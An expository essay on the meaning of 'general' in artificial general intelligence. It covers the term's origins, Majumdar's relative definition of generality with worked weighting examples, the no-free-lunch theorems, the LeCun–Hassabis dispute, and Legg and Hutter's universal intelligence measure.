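# What "general" means in artificial general intelligence, and how breadth is measured

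## What is claimed when a system is called general

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that could do roughly the whole range of intellectual work that people do, as opposed to a system built for one job, such as playing chess. Several companies describe building it as their goal, and researchers disagree about whether anyone has already done so. Much of that disagreement comes from the word "general". It describes performance over many tasks, but the people who use it rarely specify which tasks, how much each one counts, or how well the system must do them. Two people can accept the same test results and still disagree about whether a system is general because they have different sets of tasks in mind.

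### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the term appears to be in Gubrud (1997), *Nanotechnology and International Security*, which argued that molecular manufacturing and advanced AI could set off an arms race that nobody could stabilise. Gubrud defined advanced artificial general intelligence as AI that rivals or surpasses the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and could take over from people in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations". His examples included organising a mine, piloting an airplane and planning a battle. He did not require consciousness or any other competence that the job did not call for. The first definition therefore included a list of tasks, which Gubrud chose because he wanted to know when a state could produce weapons and fight without people.

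The phrase spread from a later proposal rather than from Gubrud's paper. Around 2002 the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI under the working title "Real AI". According to Goertzel, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, he asked friends for something less controversial, and Shane Legg, who had worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "artificial general intelligence". In another account, published by the research institute MIRI, Goertzel said he had a problem with the working title because narrow AI is also real AI. He also objected to "strong AI", the inventor Ray Kurzweil's term, because its opposite is "weak AI" and the chess computer Deep Blue was strong at chess. Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later. He dates the book to 2005, while IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* dates his popularising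 of the term to 2007.

The term "artificial general intelligence" was meant to exclude systems like Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes the term as a reaction by researchers who thought their field had narrowed to single tasks such as games and lost sight of its original aim. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, remembers it as a pejorative that separated colleagues doing meaningful work from everyone else, although the "narrow" work on games later helped advance the whole field.

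### Five meanings of "general"

The plainest meaning is doing many tasks. Pennachin and Goertzel, in *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, the opening chapter of their book, describe the goal as software that can "solve a variety of complex problems in a variety of different domains". On this wording alone, a company could build a general system by putting a thousand specialist programs behind a menu, provided that something picked the right program each time. (Pennachin and Goertzel also wanted autonomy, which the menu would lack.)

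Many people would feel that a list of tasks misses the point, usually because it leaves out a single ability behind them. Psychologists have a candidate for such an ability in humans, the g factor, a statistical dimension that reflects the tendency of people who do well on one kind of mental test to do well on others. Goertzel considered the connection to g one of the strengths of the name "artificial general intelligence". In this sense, calling a system "general" is a claim about what causes its performance, and a list of successes cannot settle it. This is also the most disputed meaning. The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that there is "no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural", because different problems require different abilities, and these can conflict. Young children, for example, learn fast and flexibly but are poor long-term planners. This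 is a serious objection to the idea of a single underlying ability, but a much weaker objection to the claim that a system does many tasks, which could be true however many abilities the system has.

"General" can also mean being able to learn new tasks. Voss (2002), in *Essentials of general intelligence*, described this as "the ability to learn anything". A system with this ability could have no practical use until someone trains it. The menu of specialists, by contrast, can already do many tasks but cannot learn new ones.

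A system may also be called general because it can, in principle, do any task. Pennachin and Goertzel conceded that human intelligence is "not all that general", a point that writers on AGI often forget. Evolution fitted people for social interaction, vision and movement. For many other problems they need slow and cumbersome methods such as mathematics and computer programming, so they are general only "in principle". A person with paper, a rule book and unlimited time can carry out any calculation that a computer can, but would be too slow to be worth hiring for it.

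The last meaning of "general" is that a system can do what humans do. Gubrud's definition uses this meaning but limits it to industry and war. The much later *A Definition of AGI* also uses it, requiring a system to match or exceed a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency". This meaning at least points to a list of tasks, though someone still has to write the list, and it has shrunk over the years. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, predicted a machine that would read Shakespeare and grease a car. Mitchell notes that as machines continued to struggle with handling physical objects, the common definitions narrowed to cognitive tasks, and then to what a person can do at a computer with an internet connection.

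Evidence that a system is general in one of these senses may not show that it is general in the others. High scores on the bar exam and a dozen other professional exams are decent evidence that a system can do many tasks of the kind found in exams. As Mitchell points out, a system could get those scores by repeating its training data rather than by learning flexibly, so they are weak evidence that it can learn new tasks. They also do not show that the system can do what a person with the same scores could do outside exams.

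### Breadth and level

A system's level is how well it does the tasks it can do, and its breadth is how much of some wider set of tasks it can do at all. A pocket calculator has a superhuman level because it multiplies eight-digit numbers faster and more reliably than any person, but its breadth is close to zero. Pennachin and Goertzel remark that people cannot imitate one without unreasonably long delays. Deep Blue was also superhuman but narrow, though its task, chess, was more impressive. A system might instead have great breadth at a low level, doing hundreds of different office jobs, each about as well as an untrained temp.

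*Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence* (Goertzel, 2010) gives separate mathematical definitions of an agent's capability to achieve goals in environments, relative to a prior distribution over both, and its "degree of generality", which is meant to distinguish general AI from narrow AI. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind made a similar separation in a grid, with performance grades up to "superhuman" on one axis and narrow or general on the other.

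An average score does not separate how many tasks a system can do from how well it does them. Suppose system X scores 0.5 out of 1 on every task in a set, and system Y scores 1 on half the tasks and 0 on the rest. X succeeds at every task if 0.4 counts as success and at none if 0.6 does, while Y succeeds at half either way. Which system is broader therefore depends on the standard for success, even though both average 0.5.

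### The parts of a complete claim

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, proposes that nobody should write "A is AGI" without saying relative to what. His notation is AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B), and he keeps two further numbers, θ and δ, as constants that the speaker fixes alongside. Writing those two into the list as well gives the full form:

A is general relative to (T, μ, Π, θ, δ, B).

- A is the system. If the software around a model (its harness) controls memory, tools or repeated attempts, then A has to include that software, since the model alone may do worse.
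- T is the task class, the set of tasks over which A is supposed to be general. For Majumdar a single task has two parts, an environment to act in and a rule that turns the record of what happened there into a score.
- μ (mu) is the weighting. It gives each task in T a share of the total, and the shares add up to 1. One can read a share as importance or as the chance that the task comes up.
- Π (capital pi) is the performance measure. It gives A's score on a task, usually the average over many runs, on a scale from 0 to 1. Where a run either succeeds or fails, Π is just the success rate.
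- θ (theta) is the bar, the score at which a task counts as done.
- δ (delta) is the permitted share of failures, by weight. With δ = 0.3, A may miss the bar on tasks that make up 30% of the total.
- B is the resource budget: computing power, memory, number of examples, time, and calls to outside tools.

The claim is then that a task drawn from T according to μ has at least a 1 − δ chance of being one that A does at or above the bar within the budget. In symbols, with τ (tau) for the task drawn:

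P( Π(τ, A; B) ≥ θ ) ≥ 1 − δ.

θ and δ are easy to confuse because both of them tolerate failure. θ tolerates failed attempts within a task, and δ tolerates failed tasks. A system that gets every task right nine times in ten and a system that is flawless on nine tasks in ten and hopeless on the tenth have the same overall success rate, but they are very different things to work with. The first would need checking everywhere. With the second, one mainly needs to know which task to keep away from it.

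The resource budget, B, matters just as much. Majumdar points out that a false claim of generality that specifies no budget can become true merely because somebody bought more computing power. Without B, "general" means "able in principle to do any task." Rather than set a fixed budget, which only limits computation, Goertzel divided capability by the computation the agent used, which rewards using less.

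The formula captures only some of what people have meant by "general". It fits doing many tasks and covering what humans do. It also fits learning, if T consists of unfamiliar tasks and B limits the number of examples. It cannot express the idea of one ability behind many tasks, because it refers only to results. This condition is the first of Majumdar's nine, which also include transfer from one task to the next, robustness when a task changes slightly, and calibrated confidence.

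The six items need to be stated when speaker and listener don't share a context that supplies them. In ordinary speech they often do, which is why people can use "tall" without naming a comparison class. Majumdar holds that "A is AGI" does not denote a well-defined property without an explicit weighting, or at least an explicit range of weightings. That seems a little too strong as an account of ordinary speech, but arguments about AGI often include people who don't share a context, such as an economist thinking about payrolls and a psychologist thinking about memory tests.

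### "All", "most" and "a wide range of"

Published definitions usually compress T, μ and δ into a quantifier, and the quantifiers differ a great deal in strength.

A claim about "all" tasks in T sets δ to zero. A single failure refutes it, so anyone who may add tasks to T can refute it by adding one hard task. Majumdar excludes such claims from his definition partly because the verdict would depend only on the system's worst task, leaving no degrees of generality.

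OpenAI's charter, as Scientific American quotes it, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "Most" sets δ somewhere below a half, but it could refer to tasks, hours or wages, and each gives a different weighting. It also permits very large gaps, since a system that outperformed people at 51% of the work and could not begin the other 49% would still outperform them at "most" of it.

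"A wide range of" tasks means many varied tasks, but the phrase does not fix any δ because it doesn't specify what share of the whole they make up. For example, in a class of 1,000 tasks across 20 fields, a system that can do ten tasks in each field covers a wide range but fails at 80% of the class. The DeepMind grid uses this phrase for general systems, and Scientific American observed that the paper did not specify the tasks or how many of them separate a narrow system from a general one.

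The three phrases "all", "most" and "a wide range of" can be only partly ranked by strength. A system that can do all tasks can also do most of them, but it could do most without doing a wide range. For example, if programming carries 60% of the weight, a system that can only program does most of the work by weight. The strength of each claim also depends on which tasks are counted. Doing all the tasks on a short list may be a far smaller achievement than doing most of the tasks on a long one.

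### A worked example

Suppose a firm tests a system on four tasks: translating a letter, fixing a short program, summarising a contract, and planning a month of deliveries. The system passes the first three and fails the fourth. The firm requires success on 70% of the tasks by weight, so δ is 0.3.

| Task | Result | Equal weights | Unequal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating a letter | success | 0.25 | 0.2 |
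| Fixing a program | success | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| Summarising a contract | success | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| Planning deliveries | failure | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| Weight of successes | | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Verdict at 70% | | pass | fail |

The system is the same in both columns. Whether it passes depends on whether planning has more than 0.3 of the weight, and a haulage company and a law firm would reasonably weight planning differently. Majumdar proves the general result that a system can satisfy his definition under one weighting and fail it under another.

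Equal weights are less neutral than they look, because dividing the work into tasks also sets the weights. If the firm splits planning into two entries, routes and loads, and the system can do neither, the equal-weight score drops to three out of five, or 60%, which is too low to pass. If the firm instead splits translation into letters and manuals, and the system can do both, the score rises to 80%.

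Some systems can be compared in breadth without weighting the tasks. If one system does everything another does and more, with the same bar and budget, it is at least as broad under any weighting. This gives a definite meaning to Goertzel's remark that although "no real-world intelligence will ever be totally general", some systems are more general than others. If each system can do something the other cannot, which one is broader depends on the weighting.

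### The reference class problem

Philosophers of probability have worked on a closely related problem since the nineteenth century. Suppose that 70% of 60-year-old women live to 80, as do 50% of smokers that age and 85% of marathon runners that age. A 60-year-old woman who smokes and runs marathons belongs to all three classes. All three figures can be correct, so it is unclear which one is her probability of reaching 80.

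This is the reference class problem, in which the probability of a single event changes with how one classifies it. Philosophers had usually treated it as a defect of frequentism, the view that probabilities are frequencies within a class. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that rival accounts also have versions of it. The classical account, which counts equally possible cases, depends on how one divides up the cases, much as the equal-weight score depended on how the firm divided up the work. Hájek also argued that the accounts that escape the problem do so by being uninformative, which leaves it unclear why probability should guide decisions.

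He then split the problem in two. The first part is the metaphysical question of what *the* probability is that she reaches 80. He answered that no such probability exists, because probability always relates two things. There is her chance given that she is a smoker, and her chance given that she is a runner, and conditional probabilities like these are the basic ones. The second part is epistemological, because she still has to choose a class to decide how much to save for old age. Hájek conceded that this part remains.

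Up to this point, generality closely parallels probability. The question of whether a system is general without qualification has to be dropped, as does the search for *the* probability. Specifying (T, μ, Π, θ, δ, B) corresponds to writing probabilities as conditional. The practical question remains in both cases, since a buyer or a regulator still has to choose a class of tasks.

Past that point the two problems differ, mostly in ways that make generality harder. For probability, the philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist, on the idea that more relevant detail gives a better estimate. For generality, narrowing defeats the purpose, because any system that can do one task is perfectly general relative to the class containing only that task. In probability, the choice of class can also be checked against outcomes. An insurer that keeps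 choosing poor classes when estimating how many women of 60 will reach 80 loses money. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025) argues that statistical methods can reduce the problem across many such predictions, even though they cannot solve it for one individual. For generality, no later event shows that T was the wrong task class for the word "general".

Specifying a purpose can partly define how broad a system needs to be. A firm that wants to know whether a system will cope with next year's orders has an ordinary forecasting problem, and it can check the forecast once those orders arrive. The result shows whether the system was broad enough for that firm. A hospital with the same system and the same test results would need to make its own assessment.

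## Averaging over every possible task

One way to avoid choosing a task class is to include every possible task and weight them all equally, so that nobody has to decide whether planning deliveries matters more than translating letters. But every system then gets the same average score, whether or not it learns anything. This follows from the no-free-lunch theorems in machine learning theory. Some researchers have since used these theorems to argue that nothing can be truly general and that AGI is a flawed goal.

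### The no-free-lunch theorems

Suppose there are only three kinds of mushroom, each either edible or not, which makes eight possible labellings (2 × 2 × 2). A learner finds out that the first kind is edible and the second is not, and has to guess about the third. Only two labellings fit what it has seen. The third kind is edible in one and inedible in the other, so either guess is right in one case out of two. The same is true of the other three pairs of labels the learner could have seen, so any learner averages 50% over all eight labellings, whether it reasons carefully or tosses a coin.

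*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) shows that, with k possible labels, each label for an unseen item is correct in exactly 1/k of the labellings that still fit the data, however many examples the learner has seen. For example, suppose a function assigns one of 19 possible values to each of 19 numbers, and the learner knows its value for three of them. About 288 quintillion functions still fit, and they divide evenly among the 19 possible answers for the next number.

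David Wolpert proved the theorem for learning from examples, most famously in a 1996 paper. Every learning algorithm has the same expected error on items outside its training data, averaged uniformly over all possible ways of labelling the items. With two possible labels, that error is one half. Algorithms can differ if the training items are scored too. In the mushroom case, a learner that remembers the two labels it saw would then get 2.5 out of 3 right on average, while one that forgets them and guesses would get 1.5.

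Cross-validation, a standard way of choosing between methods, tests each one on data held back from training and keeps the best. As Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) recount in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, Wolpert concluded from his theorem that keeping the best has no more formal justification than keeping the worst. In 1997 he and William Macready published a parallel theorem about optimisation, where a method looks for the highest point of an unknown landscape by trying one point at a time. Averaged over all possible landscapes on a finite grid, every method that never tries the same point twice does equally well, including one that picks points at random.

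Two systems with the same average score can differ in breadth, because breadth also depends on the score that counts as success. Sterkenburg and Grünwald imagine someone predicting on three successive mornings whether the breakfast oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how the earlier mornings went. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible methods of making yes-or-no predictions. Each method gets all three mornings right in one history, two right in three histories, one right in another three, and none right in the last. If success requires 60% accuracy, every method succeeds in half the histories. A forecaster who always gives a 50% chance earns half a point each morning, and so fails in all eight histories, but would succeed in all eight if the requirement were 50%. When all possible tasks count equally, hedging can therefore change a system's breadth, but learning cannot.

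### What equal weights assume

Giving every labelling the same weight is a strong assumption about the world. In the mushroom case, it makes the third label a coin toss unrelated to the other two, so no learner can beat chance. George Boole made the same point in 1854 about drawing balls from a bag. If each ball is as likely to be black as white, whatever the colours of the others, earlier draws don't help predict later ones. In a 1995 reply that Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote, Rao and colleagues called the equal weighting the definition of a "uniformly random universe, in which learning is impossible".

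Wolpert wrote that he was not claiming that algorithms are equivalent in practice, and he agreed that an uneven distribution of problems explains why some do better in the real world. He was asking what one can justify without assuming anything about the problems. He argued that anyone who rejects equal weights must justify some others. He added that uneven weightings favour algorithm A over algorithm B as often as the reverse, which makes equal weights the average case. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that this repeats the assumption one level up, by counting all weightings equally. They also think the burden of proof lies with Wolpert, who introduced the equal weights, and note that philosophers and statisticians gave up the idea of a neutral equal weighting long ago. Their case seems stronger, since even with four office tasks, equal weights produced different results depending on how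 the firm divided up the work.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald go further and doubt that there is any objective probability of one learning problem arising rather than another. This would be a serious problem for anyone trying to discover the true weighting of tasks. A claim of generality does not need a true weighting, however, because its weights can reflect how much someone cares about each task.

A weaker theorem holds without any weighting. In most standard settings, for every method that works from data alone, there is some situation in which it does badly and another method does well. No such method can therefore learn every task that some method could learn, so the claim that a system can learn "all" tasks is false in the widest sense. One system can still be broader than another. Gordon Belot showed in 2021 that, for predicting endless sequences of yes/no outcomes, for every computable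 method there is another that succeeds in all the same cases and more, so there is no broadest method in that setting.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald also point out that many standard algorithms take two inputs: the data and a model, which is a set of hypotheses that somebody considers worth trying. Theorists can then prove that a method does about as well as that set allows, and relative to a given model, cross-validation is better than its opposite. The same algorithm can be used in medicine and in banking, with a different model for each. One could call such an algorithm general, but its success depends partly on the person who chooses the model.

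How far the real world is from equal weights is partly an empirical question. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, approach it through Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string of data. At most about one string in a million has a program at least 21 bits shorter than itself, so a class that contains every possible dataset equally consists almost entirely of noise. Real datasets look very different. Goldblum and colleagues trained networks on tables and images and used them to compress the correct labels. For most of the tables and two standard image collections, the compressed labels were far shorter than random labels could have been.

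They then tried to show that one learner can exploit this structure in unrelated fields. They turned tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays, into images with one pixel per column, and trained a small image-recognition network on them. The network did well even though neighbouring pixels had nothing to do with each other. They also examined GPT-3, a language model from 2020, and found that the probability it gave to a sequence of numbers fell exponentially as the formula behind the sequence got more complicated. Even untrained copies of the older GPT-2, with random weights, favoured repetitive sequences. They also calculated that a program could match models to problems, so people need not do it by hand. If the program chose among 100 million candidate models using 20,000 held-back examples, there would be a 99% probability that the winner's score on new data from the same source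 was within 3.4 percentage points of its score on those examples.

Goldblum and colleagues conclude that the no-free-lunch theorems "should play no part" in debates about which assumptions to build into a model. This seems right as a reply to arguments that average uniformly over all tasks, but it goes too far if it also covers the weaker theorem, because a preference for simple patterns is itself an assumption and fails on some tasks. Their evidence also comes from datasets that people collected, usually because they expected to find a pattern. It shows that one learner can handle a wide range of the problems people bring to machine learning, which are a much smaller class than all possible tasks.

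### The argument that human intelligence is specialised

In December 2025 Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that the concept of general intelligence was "complete BS". He argued that humans are highly specialised and that their generality is an illusion, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS" and Deepmind CEO Hassabis fires back publicly*. In February 2026 he and three co-authors made the case at greater length in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026).

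Goldfeder and colleagues think the usual case for human generality is circular, because people define "general" by what humans can do and then conclude that humans are general. Like Pennachin and Goertzel, they hold that evolution fitted people for a narrow set of tasks, and they add that people don't notice the tasks outside that set. Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best chess player in history. They consider him good at chess only by human standards, because he loses to programs that are no longer hard to write.

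But this is evidence about level, not breadth. Carlsen fails if the bar is beating the best programs, but he easily passes if it is playing a sensible game, as could most adults after some practice. The fact that machines can beat people at many tasks does not show that people can do only a few. Echolocation, which Goldfeder and colleagues also mention, has the same weakness, since some blind people learn to find their way by clicking their tongues, though bats are far better at it.

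Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to a version of the no-free-lunch theorems about energy. If a system spreads a finite amount of energy over infinitely many tasks, the amount for each task approaches zero, so they conclude that no system able to do anything computable is feasible. The conclusion may be right, but the argument assumes that every task needs its own share. A child who learns long multiplication can do any of infinitely many sums without learning each one separately. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks have a common structure. They add, correctly, that it can hurt when the tasks compete for the same capacity. The resources a system needs to cover a class of tasks then depend on how much those tasks have in common.

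The theorems give specialists no advantage either, because a specialist and a generalist do equally well on unseen items when averaged over every possible labelling. To show that specialists win, one has to put most of the weight on the specialist's own task, as Goldfeder and colleagues do with AlphaFold, a system built to predict protein structures. They doubt that a system asked to fold both proteins and laundry would match a specialist at proteins. They may be right, but if both tasks carry weight, the protein specialist scores nothing on laundry, and a system that is slightly worse at proteins could easily have the higher average.

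### Their case against definitions of AGI

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that a useful definition of AGI must set an achievable goal, be consistent, and provide a way to measure progress. They find fault with several well-known definitions. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's measure, which scores an agent over all computable environments, is in their view unachievable with finite resources. *A Definition of AGI* uses a well-educated adult as its standard, which they consider inconsistent because human cognition is not general. Their table lists the OpenAI charter's definition, which refers to "most economically valuable work", twice under different sources. They fault it once because a subset of tasks cannot be general, and once because the set of tasks to test keeps growing.

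The charge of inconsistency works only if "general" has to mean "over all tasks whatsoever", which it doesn't in ordinary English. A general practitioner treats only humans, for example, and the job title isn't contradictory. Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate the objection that this is a quarrel about words, and reply that words matter when they name the goal of a whole field, because researchers who take humans as the model of generality may aim only to imitate them. That is a reasonable worry about what to build, but someone could share it and still accept that "general relative to human tasks" makes sense.

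Their objection that nobody can test a system on every task in an endless list is harder to dismiss. They would rather measure how fast a system adapts to new tasks that have "utility", but they don't define utility, so their proposal also needs a specified class of tasks.

### General and universal intelligence

In December 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X to LeCun's podcast remarks, saying that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. According to The Decoder, Hassabis conceded that any practical, finite system must specialise to some degree in the tasks it learns from, but argued that the architecture of a general system could in theory learn "anything computable given enough time and memory (and data)". He described both the human brain and AI foundation models, the large models behind today's chatbots, as approximate Turing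 machines.

A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to fixed rules. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that a single such machine can imitate any other with the right program. This is why a person with a rule book can match any computer, given unlimited time and paper. The physicist David Deutsch makes the related claim that people are "universal explainers", meaning that they can in principle understand anything that can be understood, given enough time and memory.

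A person with unlimited time and paper could carry out any computable task, including ones like chess that a pocket calculator can't do. But a forty-year-old home computer with unlimited memory is universal in the same sense, and nobody calls it a general intelligence. It only runs the programs it is given, and for most interesting tasks the hard part is finding the program.

Hassabis spoke of learning, which is a stronger claim than being able to run any program, and he included data among the things the system would need. For some tasks it would need all the data there is. For example, a yes/no question might depend on 60 yes/no inputs, with no pattern in the answers. The only way to learn it is to see the answer for each of about 10^18 combinations, which would take some 37 billion years at one per second, and a system that finished would have memorised a table. Even with all the data,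 no computer can do some tasks, such as predicting for every program whether it will ever stop running. Majumdar observes that a "universal problem solver" must therefore work within a restricted class of tasks, and that the restriction is then the real content of the claim.

Goldfeder and colleagues give Hassabis a similar reply. They doubt that brains are even approximately equivalent to Turing machines, but say it would not matter if they were, because people with finite memory, time and attention can represent only "an infinitesimal fraction" of possible functions. A rough count supports this. If a brain can store 10^16 bits, or about 100 bits for each of 10^14 connections between neurons, it can be in at most 2^(10^16) different states, so it can implement at most that many functions. There are about 2^(10^18) possible yes/no functions of 60 yes/no inputs. The brain can implement fewer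 than one in 2^(10^17) of these, and its eyes alone supply far more than 60 inputs.

This count applies to anything with finite memory. A data centre with 10,000 times the storage would run out at 67 inputs. The count therefore cannot show that one system, human or machine, is narrower than another. Nearly all the functions that a brain misses are also patternless tables of the kind that Goldblum and colleagues found to be unlike real data, so missing them is no practical loss.

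Resource limits matter more when they rule out tasks that people want done. Goldfeder and colleagues give the example of planning, whose standard forms become intractable in the worst case as the problems grow. Resource limits also bear on Hassabis's description of AI models. Goldblum and colleagues point out that a transformer, the design behind most current language models, does a bounded amount of computation on each input. It can do more by writing out its reasoning, but it can read only a limited length of text, so on its own it is not equivalent to a Turing machine. A harness that lets the model save notes in files and read them back relaxes this limit, much as paper does for a person.

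Much of the dispute is therefore about the budget, B. Hassabis is largely right that a general architecture could learn anything computable if B is unlimited, but Goldfeder and colleagues are right that every system covers almost none of the possible functions under any realistic limit. Neither result helps much in deciding which of two systems is broader.

Hassabis made another argument that does not rely on unlimited resources. He found it amazing that people with brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess, science and the 747. Those people had limited time and memory, and their inventions are hard to explain if humans adapt well only within the range of tasks they evolved for, because no ancestor had to design an airliner. A defender of that view could answer that evolution favoured planning and toolmaking, which eventually produced airliners. But a range that includes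 designing airliners is so broad that calling humans specialised contradicts very little of what most people meant by calling them general.

### Majumdar's theorems on changing the weights

If weighting every task equally doesn't work, someone has to choose the weights. According to Majumdar's relativity theorem, that choice can change whether a system passes. The proof takes only a few lines. Suppose a system scores higher on one task than on another, say 0.9 and 0.3, and the passing score is set between them, at 0.6. The system passes if all the weight is on the first task and fails if all the weight is on the second.

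Most of this result follows from the definition. If generality is defined relative to a weighting of tasks, the only open question is whether changing the weighting can change whether a system counts as general, and it obviously can for a system that is better at some tasks than at others. The proof also relies on the trivial case of a class in which only one task counts. Strictly, it covers only the breadth condition. Majumdar also requires, for example, that practice on some tasks improves performance on others, and setting the threshold between two scores does not guarantee that. This gap is probably easy to fill, because the theorem needs only one suitable system. The theorem would not persuade someone who thinks of general intelligence as a single underlying ability, since that person would reject the definition.

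Another way to avoid choosing a weighting is to require good performance under every possible one. In a companion theorem, Majumdar shows that a system's lowest average over all weightings equals its score on its worst task. An average cannot be lower than the lowest score in it, and it equals that score when all the weight is on that task. Requiring a high average under every weighting is therefore the same as requiring a high score on every task.

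His most striking claim is that "arbitrarily small" changes in the weighting can destroy generality. He measures the size of a change by the largest difference it makes to the weight of any group of tasks. To construct a damaging change, he scales all the existing weights down by a factor of 1 − η (eta) and gives the freed weight, η, to a task that the system fails. Suppose the system used to succeed on a share p of the tasks by weight. It now succeeds on (1 − η)p. If the definition requires 1 − δ, the system fails when

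η > 1 − (1 − δ)/p.

For a system that succeeds on 95% of the tasks when the requirement is 90%, η has to exceed 1 − 0.90/0.95, or about 5.3%, so an arbitrarily small change is not enough. Majumdar's proof covers only changes larger than δ, which is 10% here, but he states the conclusion for changes of any size. That broader conclusion would be correct only for a system that meets the requirement exactly.

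One can also turn the calculation around. A change of size η lowers the share of successes by at most η, however cleverly someone designs it. A system that exceeds the requirement by five percentage points therefore stays above it under every change smaller than five points. With a requirement of 90%, the figures are:

| Share of tasks the system does | Change that Majumdar's construction must exceed | Change that any construction must exceed |
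|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0% | 0% |
| 95% | 5.3% | 5% |
| 99% | 9.1% | 9% |

So the smaller a system's margin, the more easily it loses generality in this sense. Even a margin of five points may be too small in practice. A law firm that uses the system might take on a new kind of case that makes up one job in fifteen, or about 6.7% of its work. If the system cannot do that work, it no longer meets the firm's requirement, even though it does everything else as well as before.

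## Weighting possible tasks by their simplicity

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) proposed scoring agents on every possible task and giving simpler tasks more weight, so that the score would not depend on the priorities of any culture or species. But how simple a task is depends on the programming language used to describe it. Changing the language can move almost any agent from near the top of the scale to near the bottom.

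### How the measure works

Legg and Hutter condensed several informal definitions of intelligence into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula replaces "a wide range" with an exact set of environments and an exact weight for each.

In their setup, an agent is anything that chooses actions based on what has happened so far. An environment answers each action with an observation and a reward, which is a number. In one of their examples, a player guesses whether two tossed 50-cent coins will show zero, one or two heads, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. The guess is the action, how the coins land is the observation, and the reward is a dollar or nothing. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one head. If the coins are biased, an agent that learns from earlier tosses can do better. The agent isn't told its goal and has to work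 it out from the rewards, as an animal does in training.

V(π, μ) is the total reward that an agent π (pi) can expect in an environment μ. (Majumdar used μ for a weighting, but here it is a single environment.) Legg and Hutter allow only environments, including random ones, that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. There are infinitely many of these, so they cannot all have the same positive weight, because the weights would add up to infinity.

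Legg and Hutter based their unequal weights on Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Most people asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6 and 8, but its next value is 58. Intelligence tests count 10 as correct, so they already reward a preference for simplicity, and Legg and Hutter wanted their measure to reward it too. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

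They measured simplicity by K, the Kolmogorov complexity that Goldblum and colleagues applied to datasets. Here it is the length in bits of an environment's shortest program on a chosen computer, called the reference machine. Each extra bit in an environment's shortest program halves its weight. The agent's score, Υ (upsilon), is the weighted sum over all the environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ).

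These weights resemble the chances of writing each program by tossing a coin for every bit. A particular 10-bit program would come up once in 1,024 attempts, and a particular 20-bit program about once in a million.

Deep Blue gets a very low score, because it only plays chess and the rules of chess take many bits to describe. Legg and Hutter argue that a much cruder agent would score higher. This agent keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation, and tries a random action a tenth of the time, so it can exploit simple regularities in many environments. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had designed earlier, gets the highest score. It considers every computable environment that fits its experience, gives the simpler ones more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, partly because no program can compute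 K in general.

Υ has no resource budget. Legg and Hutter left it out deliberately, arguing that a rat with human-level problem-solving abilities would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain is smaller. Like any average, Υ also combines breadth and level in one number, and it may measure little breadth. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, estimate that about 16 environments, those with a complexity of 4 bits or less, would carry about 95% of the weight. An agent that mastered only those environments would far outscore one that mastered every environment except them.

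### Changing the reference machine

Suppose agent A earns the full reward in environment 1 and nothing elsewhere, while agent B earns the full reward in environment 2 and nothing elsewhere. On one reference machine, environment 1 has a complexity of 2 bits and environment 2 has a complexity of 5 bits. On another machine, these values are swapped.

| | Score of A | Score of B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
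| First machine | 2^(−2) = 0.25 | 2^(−5) ≈ 0.03 | A |
| Second machine | 2^(−5) ≈ 0.03 | 2^(−2) = 0.25 | B |

The invariance theorem limits how much K can change between universal machines, but even a small change in K can greatly alter Υ. Any universal machine can run a translator for programs written for another, so switching machines lengthens the shortest program by at most the length of the translator. For any two machines, the values of K therefore differ by at most a constant c bits, whatever is being described. An extra 100 bits hardly matters when compressing a file of a million bits. In Υ, however, K is an exponent, so a fixed difference in bits changes a task's weight by a fixed factor. In the table, a difference of 3 bits divides A's score by 8 and multiplies B's by 8, which is enough to reverse an eightfold lead.

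In general, the theorem guarantees that A stays ahead only if A's score is more than 2^(2c) times B's. If c is 100 bits, about the length of a dozen typed characters, that factor is roughly 10^60. Since no score exceeds 1, the guarantee applies only when B scores below about 10^(−60).

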